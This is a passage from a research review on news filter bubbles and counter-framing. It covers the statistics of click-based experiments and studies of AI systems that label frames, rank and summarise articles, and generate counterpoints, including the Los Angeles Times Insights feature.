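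If inertia is the main problem, giving readers more control should help. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024) with 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Everyone voted on 30 political articles, and a recommender learned from the votes. Half also had sliders that showed which political stance the recommender was favoring on each of 11 topics and let them change it. The system sent them to the sliders after every five articles.

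Articles had scores from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). For people with sliders, recommendations moved an average of 0.20 points closer to zero, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Within the slider group, people whose recommendations started out extreme used the sliders to make them milder, while those who started with mild ones moved slightly towards the extremes.

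The variety of stances fell by about the same amount in both groups. Many people with sliders moved from one side towards the centre and then stayed in a narrow range, which would give them few competing frames. The design of the sliders may be part of the reason. Someone could ask for centrist articles on taxes, but not for both liberal and conservative ones. The Facebook list let people add an opposing outlet without giving up their own, which may be why it produced a more varied mix.

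The people without sliders overestimated how politically diverse their reading had been. Most agreed at first that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but agreement dropped substantially after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of the articles' stances. Readers who already feel well informed about both sides have little reason to open a counter-frame, so a chart like this could make them more willing to open one. The study did not test this, because it ended before anyone could act on the chart.

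Inertia may explain which outlets people follow, and preference may explain which articles they open. People rarely choose which outlets to follow, and they do so mostly by accident, so a single prompt can change a lot. They choose articles many times a day and can favor agreeable ones each time. The health care experiment shows that even a mild preference for agreeable articles can accompany firmer opinions. A news site could prompt readers to agree to see opposing outlets, but it would still have to get them to open the articles.

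### What happens to an effect when most people don't click

Suppose that reading a counter-framed article moves opinion by 0.2 SD, and that 15% of the people offered it open it. This is an illustration, though 15% is more than Blendle's rate for a single article. If the offer does nothing to the other 85%, the average effect on everyone offered the article is

0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 SD

An effect this small is also much harder to detect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about

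2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The effect is squared, so an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

| Share who open the article | Average effect on everyone offered it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (forced reading) | 0.2 SD | 390 |
| 50% | 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 15% | 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 8.7% (one differently framed article on Blendle) | 0.017 SD | 52,000 |

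A forced-reading experiment with 800 people would therefore probably find an effect, while a trial of the same article with 5,000 people on a news site probably would not, even though both were measuring the same change in the same kind of reader. A trial the size of Blendle's would have good power only if the article moved those who opened it by about 0.8 SD, four times the effect assumed here.

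Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking for people's opinions beforehand. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the 17,400 to about 8,900. Dividing the average effect by the share who clicked, as in the field experiments, recovers the 0.2 SD but multiplies the margin of error by almost seven, so it doesn't make a weak result more certain.

A more efficient method is to offer everyone a second article under the same neutral headline and randomly assign the version people get when they click. Researchers then compare the two groups of clickers. They need about 390 people in each group, which means offering the article to roughly 5,200 people. This method can't measure the headline's effect, and the headline may be the only part that most people see. A headline with a word like "sham" could influence the 85% who never click, but the calculation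 above assumes that it doesn't.

### The people who click

Even a precise estimate for people who click may not apply to people who don't. In *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading*, Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues (2025) studied confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that fit one's existing beliefs. In a lab, they asked people to rank headlines by how much they wanted to read them, recall posts from a Twitter-like feed and judge how reliable the posts were. Confirmation bias was stronger among people with strong political beliefs, among those who tended to think with little effort, and when people felt that a post raised a strong issue.

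A site might most want to reach these people with a counter-frame, but they are probably among the least likely to open it. The result about strong issues is also a problem for recommenders, because readers may be least willing to look at a second viewpoint on the stories where it seems most valuable.

An invented example shows what this does to the average. Half of a site's readers are curious, and 25% of them open the counter-framed article. It moves them by only 0.1 SD because they have heard most of the arguments before. The other half are committed to one side, and only 5% of them open it, but it would move them by 0.3 SD. If everyone had to read the article, the average effect would be 0.2 SD. Since 15% of readers open it overall, the simple calculation predicts an average of 0.03 SD. The true figure is

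0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.02 SD

That is a third smaller, because most of the clicks come from the people with least to gain.

The difference could also go the other way. Curious readers may pay more attention and change their minds more than committed readers, who might only argue with an article they had to read. Some people click on an opposing article because it makes them angry, and they may come away liking the other side less. To find out which happens, a site would have to measure readers' views before offering the article, then report clicks and effects separately for people with weak and strong opinions.

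## Tests and case reports of AI systems that find, recommend or summarise frames

Before a site can offer the "sham" article as an alternative to the "deal" article, someone has to work out that the two frame the deal differently. Researchers can do this by hand for an experiment with a few articles. A site with hundreds of new articles a day would use software for this, and the software might also choose the second article and summarise it. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and often without readers.

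### Ranking articles by frame

Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, built a recommender that can favor articles framed differently from those a reader has been clicking on.

1. A language model labels each article with one of 15 frames, such as "economic", "morality" or "crime and punishment". Many articles contain several frames, but the model records only the most prominent.
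2. The recommender calculates how similar each new article is to the articles the reader has clicked, once for content and once for frame. It expresses both results in standard deviations above or below the average.
3. It ranks the articles by

score = content similarity + λ × frame similarity

If λ is zero, frames don't affect the ranking. A positive λ favours frames the reader usually clicks on, and a negative λ favours less familiar ones. In an invented example, one article scores 1.2 for content and 1.5 for frame, and another scores 0.8 and −1.0. With λ at zero, the first article ranks higher. With λ at −0.4, its total falls to 0.6 (1.2 − 0.4 × 1.5) and the second article's rises to 1.2 (0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0), so the article with the less familiar frame ranks higher.

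The researchers evaluated the resulting lists using three measures. Each uses a standard formula for how much two distributions differ, and a higher score means a bigger difference.

- **Calibration** compares the frames in the recommendations with those in the reader's history.
- **Representation** compares the frames in the recommendations with those in all the available articles.
- **Activation** compares how emotional the recommendations are with how emotional the site's articles usually are.

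The names of these scores can be misleading. A high calibration score means that the list departs from the reader's habits, and a high representation score can result from showing either too much of a common frame or more of a rare one.

The table shows the results for a Brazilian news portal and a Danish tabloid. Accuracy is the chance, in percent, that the recommender ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader skipped, so random guessing would score 50.

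| Site and setting | Accuracy | Calibration (frames) | Representation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, λ = 0 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 58.6 |
| Brazil, λ = −0.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 | 48.5 | 58.0 |
| Brazil, λ = −1 | 66.8 | 78.5 | 49.8 | 58.5 |
| Denmark, λ = 0 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| Denmark, λ = −0.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 72.7 | 59.2 |
| Denmark, λ = −1 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 60.9 |

On the Brazilian site, the moderate setting moved calibration by 7 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points. The extreme setting moved calibration by only 3 more points and lowered accuracy by another 8. On the Danish site, the extreme setting was worse than the moderate one on accuracy, calibration and representation.

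Dattawad and colleagues report that their method increased exposure to frames readers had not clicked before by up to 50%. At the extreme setting, the average Brazilian reader's list had 1.8 new frames and the average Danish reader's had 0.2. The Danish readers had already clicked on about 12 of the 15 frames, compared with about 4 for the Brazilians, so few new frames remained to show them.

All of these results come from logs of past clicks. No reader saw the re-ranked lists, so "exposure" means only that an article would have appeared in one. The logs can't show whether anyone would have opened the article, noticed its frame or changed their opinion. The accuracy figures are also partly hypothetical, because people made the logged clicks on pages that another system had arranged.

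A new frame is also not necessarily a counter-frame. A "morality" article and a "crime" article might both condemn the same politician, while an article saying that immigrants take jobs and one saying that they create jobs could both count as "economic". The method doesn't keep to one event either, because frames are related to news sections and asking for a different frame often brings up a different subject. Someone who had read about the budget deal might get a story about a trial.

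Researchers normally test news recommenders on logs. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 98 used the same Microsoft dataset. The popular public datasets record clicks but not the viewpoints in the articles, which a recommender would need in order to learn to pair opposing viewpoints.

### How reliable the frame labels are

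The labels in the Brazilian and Danish study were often wrong. The labelling model chose the right frame for 67% of English test articles and 53% of Portuguese ones. It was particularly weak on three frames that it assigned often. It labelled half of the Danish articles "morality" or "fairness and equality", and more than a quarter of the Brazilian ones "quality of life". Some of the new frames in the recommendations may therefore be labelling errors, and Dattawad and colleagues warn that such errors could distort their measures.

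Larger language models do better. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) had two people develop a list of seven frames in American coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic and label 100 articles. The researchers then gave several models the same task and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Who labelled the articles | Kappa |
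|---|---|
| Two people, before discussing their disagreements | 0.57 |
| Two people, after discussing them | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with and without extra training | 0.48 and 0.46 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 did about as well as a person on a first attempt. The comparison with the second human score is a little unfair, because the models had to match labels that one of the two coders had settled on after talking to the other. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

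If a list of frames ignores which side an article is on, better models won't fix that. One of the seven mpox frames, "preparedness and surveillance", included both calls for aggressive public health measures and opposition to them, so even a perfect label would not help a recommender distinguish the two. *Newsalyze* has the opposite weakness, since it records whom an article favors but not on what grounds.

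### Recognising a frame without being able to undo it

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, September 2026) tested whether a model that can identify a frame can also remove it. The model GLM-5.2 wrote nine slanted versions of each of 60 news articles, keeping the facts and recording every edit. Some versions used more judgemental words. Others changed who was the subject of a sentence, or moved facts up or down the article.

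Three Chinese models then had to identify whether and how each article was slanted and rewrite it with as little framing as possible, without access to the original.

| Model | Identified the type and direction of the slant | Flagged an article without added slant | Edits undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.8% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.0% | 25.0% | 6.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31.2% | 75.4% | 5.4% |

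The rewrites kept most of the facts, with scores of about 0.84 out of 1, but undid very few of the edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the slant, it reversed only 75 of 1,052 edits (7.1%). Changes to the order of facts were the hardest to undo. Kimi was by far the best at identifying slant, but it also flagged three-quarters of the articles with no added slant, as a reader might if training had only made them more suspicious. Some of the articles with no added slant may have been slightly slanted to begin with, but probably not three-quarters of them.

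The test is stricter than a news site would need. The facts in an article can be ordered fairly in many ways, but a model gets credit only if it reverses the recorded edit, so its rewrite could be less slanted than these figures imply. Liu also tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, a site shouldn't assume that its AI has neutralised an article just because the AI correctly described what was wrong with it.

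### Headlines that sway the models

Frames can also affect a model's own judgement, which matters if a recommender uses a model to decide which stories are important. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 60 events and had four Chinese models rate them on five-point scales. The models were DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0.

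Compared with a plain headline, emotional headlines with a rounded number raised the models' ratings of the event's severity by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive headlines lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. The models also rated emotional headlines as more misleading, which is reasonable, but their severity ratings should not have changed because the event was the same each time.

Giving the models the article along with the headline reduced the distortion in severity by 54% to 80%. Any system that now judges stories by their headlines alone could easily make the same improvement. Without it, a recommender that favored important events would tend to favor the outlet with the most alarming headline. This would be a bad way to choose a counter-frame if hostile or negative news worsens feelings towards the other party, as some of the field experiments suggest.

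Zhou and Zhang changed several features of the headlines at once, so it isn't clear whether the emotional words or the numbers had more effect. They also had 20 people rate how misleading some of the headlines were. Switching from a plain headline to one with a negative verb raised people's ratings by 0.76 points and the models' by 0.33 to 1.06, so the models may be about as easily swayed as human readers.

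### What happens to a frame in a summary

Many readers will see an AI summary of the second article instead of the article itself. Research findings appear to conflict on whether summaries add or remove framing.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, analysed 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles. For one article, the human-written summary said that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary said that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". Both can be true, but the model's summary tells readers how to judge the event.

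A panel of three OpenAI models decided whether each summary was framed. The researchers compared 320 of these verdicts with an expert's. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and saw a frame in 16.3% of the summaries that the panel had called unframed. The researchers used these rates to correct the totals. If the panel called 60 of 100 summaries framed, for example, the corrected figure would be

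60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163 ≈ 53

By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the larger models framed a higher share. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a fluent and accurate summary can add a frame.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets on the left, right and centre. The summaries came from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser.

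On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge was the most accurate, at 88.3%, and Chrome the least, at 76.6%.

A language model rated the slant of each article and its summary. Summaries reduced slant more often than they added it. About 31% of slanted articles got a more neutral summary, and 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% got a less angry summary.

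Summaries of the other 69% or so of slanted articles were no more neutral than the originals. Some of these summaries will have lost the angry tone but kept the slant. Readers notice loaded words more easily than emphasis, so such a summary might look fairer than the article while being just as one-sided. Xia and colleagues did not test readers, so this is only a possibility.

The two studies also measured different things. Pastorino and Moosavi compared AI summaries with human ones and counted any frame, including non-political ones like "scandal". Xia and colleagues compared summaries with the full articles and looked at political slant. A summary can be less partisan than the full article and still be more dramatic than a BBC journalist's one-sentence summary.

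The reduction in slant was also uneven. Articles favorable to Republicans got a more neutral summary 41% of the time, compared with 23% for articles critical of them. For Democrats the two rates were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues concluded from examples that the gap may simply reflect how articles express these views. A reader who compares two AI summaries would still more often see the case for the Republicans toned down than the case against them.

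Removing a frame can help or hinder someone who wants to show readers competing frames. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) treats the moral framing that an AI summary can drop from an article as a loss. Telling the model to keep morally charged words preserved more of the framing without making the summaries worse. A site could use this method to summarise the "sham" article as the accusation it is, instead of as a report on government spending.

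### Slanted summaries can change opinions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a one-sided summary affects readers' attitudes when the other side is on the same page. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary was already in the results.

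People who saw the summary of benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favorably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary. The summary of harms lowered ratings by 0.40 points. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two summaries left people about half a standard deviation apart after seeing the same 12 results. The summary of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy support by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, while the summary of benefits had no clear effect on either.

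The slanted summary still changed attitudes when the results were balanced. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, even though there was more to read, so some may have read the summary and skimmed the rest. The harms summary changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, which fits the older evidence that people give too much weight to information they see early. The benefits summary also had more effect at the top, but that difference could be due to chance.

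These numbers may not apply directly to political news, because participants could not click on the results, the researchers measured attitudes immediately, and most people probably care less about artificial sweeteners than about their party. The benefits summary had a larger effect on people who knew less about the issue, so an AI summary of a new story, such as the details of a budget deal, may have more influence than one about abortion.

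According to *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Fisher and colleagues found that partisan chatbots shifted people's policy opinions and their choices about how to divide a budget, even when the chatbot opposed their own party. The chatbots did this largely through framing, for instance by stressing security or fairness. People who recognised the bias were swayed almost as much as those who didn't, which is some of the most direct evidence that people can notice bias and still be influenced by a frame.

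Warnings given in advance seem to work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. Those who first read that its training data favored sources on the other political side were less persuaded. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so the warning made people less receptive to better information. They may have dismissed ChatGPT as a political opponent without looking harder at its arguments.

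### One article for each side, but not equally strong

Suppose a recommender shows a supporter of the budget deal one article for it and a weak one against it. A site that counts viewpoints would call this balanced. It could easily overlook the risk that the reader ends up supporting the deal more than before, through the contrast effect that Chong and Druckman described.

The ranking formula above would not prevent this, because it scores how different a frame is, not how persuasive it is. AI summaries could make the problem worse by toning down one side more than the other, as the browsers did with articles favorable to Republicans. This could happen without anyone intending it. For instance, a system could select one side's weak articles over its stronger ones because the stronger ones were behind a paywall.

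None of these studies had a recommender pick a weak counter-frame and then measured opinions, so the size of the risk is unknown. A site could check for this risk by having people from both sides rate how persuasive the articles are, as experimenters do in pretests. Using a language model instead would be cheaper, but Feroz and Kunst found benefits from milder headlines in simulated readers' responses that did not appear in real readers' responses.

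### AI counterpoints at the Los Angeles Times

On March 3, 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* introduced Insights, an AI feature that provides something close to an automatic counter-frame for opinion columns and other articles that take a stance. The newspaper's page *L.A. Times Insights* explains that the feature estimates where a piece falls on the political spectrum, summarises its ideas and adds different views on the topic. The editorial staff does not create this content, and TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that no editor reviewed it before publication.

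The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted its liberal opinion pages to reflect more points of view. Critics accused him of trying to please President Trump, which he denied.

Within a day, the newspaper removed Insights from a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California. Under the heading for different views, the AI had written that some local histories describe the 1920s Klan as a product of white Protestant culture "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". News outlets reported that the AI had defended the Klan.

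Many of those reports left out the last four words, as Arellano pointed out. With them, the sentence reads more like a criticism of the local histories. TheWrap's *LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports that the managing editor, Hector Becerra, later said people had misread a badly written sentence. Even so, the sentence appeared where readers expect an opposing view, next to a column against white supremacy. A system that must produce an opposing view for every column will sometimes produce one that few people want to defend.

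Most of the counterpoints were less dramatic. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press report, describes their tone as flat and bloodless. The counterpoint to a column on cuts to the US agency that studies oceans and weather was that Trump's supporters see the cuts as part of a broader effort to shrink government. That tells readers an opposing view exists but gives them little reason to hold it. Others were sharper, such as the claim, quoted in Euronews (2025), that Trump's actions "lack the systemic violence and ideological coherence of Hitler's regime".

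The political labels had problems too. Insights called a column by Matt Lewis, who describes himself as a Reagan Republican, "center-left", apparently because it criticised Trump. Lewis found the label amusing and the counterpoints fair. Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, argued that such labels make columns less persuasive by making it harder for readers to change their minds. Festinger's point about unexpected sources supports this, and the experiment with political labels on neutral articles supports it for liberal readers.

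The episode shows that a serious error can get past a system with no editor. It provides almost no evidence of how often that happens, because reporters write only about the columns that go wrong. The Associated Press asked the newspaper how readers were responding to Insights and got no answer. Without a comparison group, even detailed figures on clicks or complaints would not show whether the counterpoints changed anyone's opinion.

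### Labels for whole outlets

Other services classify outlets rather than individual articles. AllSides, the model for one of the displays described earlier, rates outlets from left to right. Ground News, a website and app, groups reports of the same event and shows how many came from left, centre and right outlets.

Labelling articles by their outlet's political rating is simpler and easier to explain than detecting frames, and a reader can learn from it that, say, mostly right-leaning outlets are covering a story. But an outlet's rating is only an average, so Lewis's column would be labelled liberal because a liberal newspaper printed it.

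Researchers often use these ratings as if they described individual articles. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used an existing collection of 40,000 articles from 41 outlets, in which other researchers had given each article its outlet's AllSides score. Its recommender finds users who lean the other way on a topic and suggests what those users read. Because it keeps to one topic, it comes closer to offering a counter-frame than re-ranking by frame does. The users were simulations based on opinion surveys. One simulated liberal could have a 94% chance of reading a very liberal article about abortion and a 10% chance of reading a very conservative one. The study could measure how varied the recommendations were, but it could not test whether counter-frames change opinions, because the simulated users had no opinions that could change.

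The same ratings can also make an AI system more one-sided. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) built politically slanted chatbots for an experiment on fact-checking by limiting each chatbot's web searches to outlets on one side of the AllSides chart and telling the model to express that side's principles. A label on the finished text would not reveal the search restriction, since every source the chatbot cites could be real and accurately quoted.

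### What people say they want

Xia and colleagues cite survey evidence that summaries are the AI feature that appeals most to news consumers. If so, a site could reach more people by putting both frames into one summary than by recommending a second article. But if few of those readers then opened either article, the summary alone would have to represent both sides fairly.

Surveys of this kind measure interest in an idea, and people often don't do what they say they want. In the Facebook experiments, many participants agreed to follow opposing outlets and then rarely visited them. Answers about trust also seem to depend on the product, since reactions to the *Media Bias Detector* and the rewritten FEMA article differed.

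High trust in an AI system would not show that the system is trustworthy. In the search experiment, the deliberately one-sided summary of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who generally trusted AI. Growing trust in AI news could therefore be a sign that slanted summaries are becoming more persuasive.
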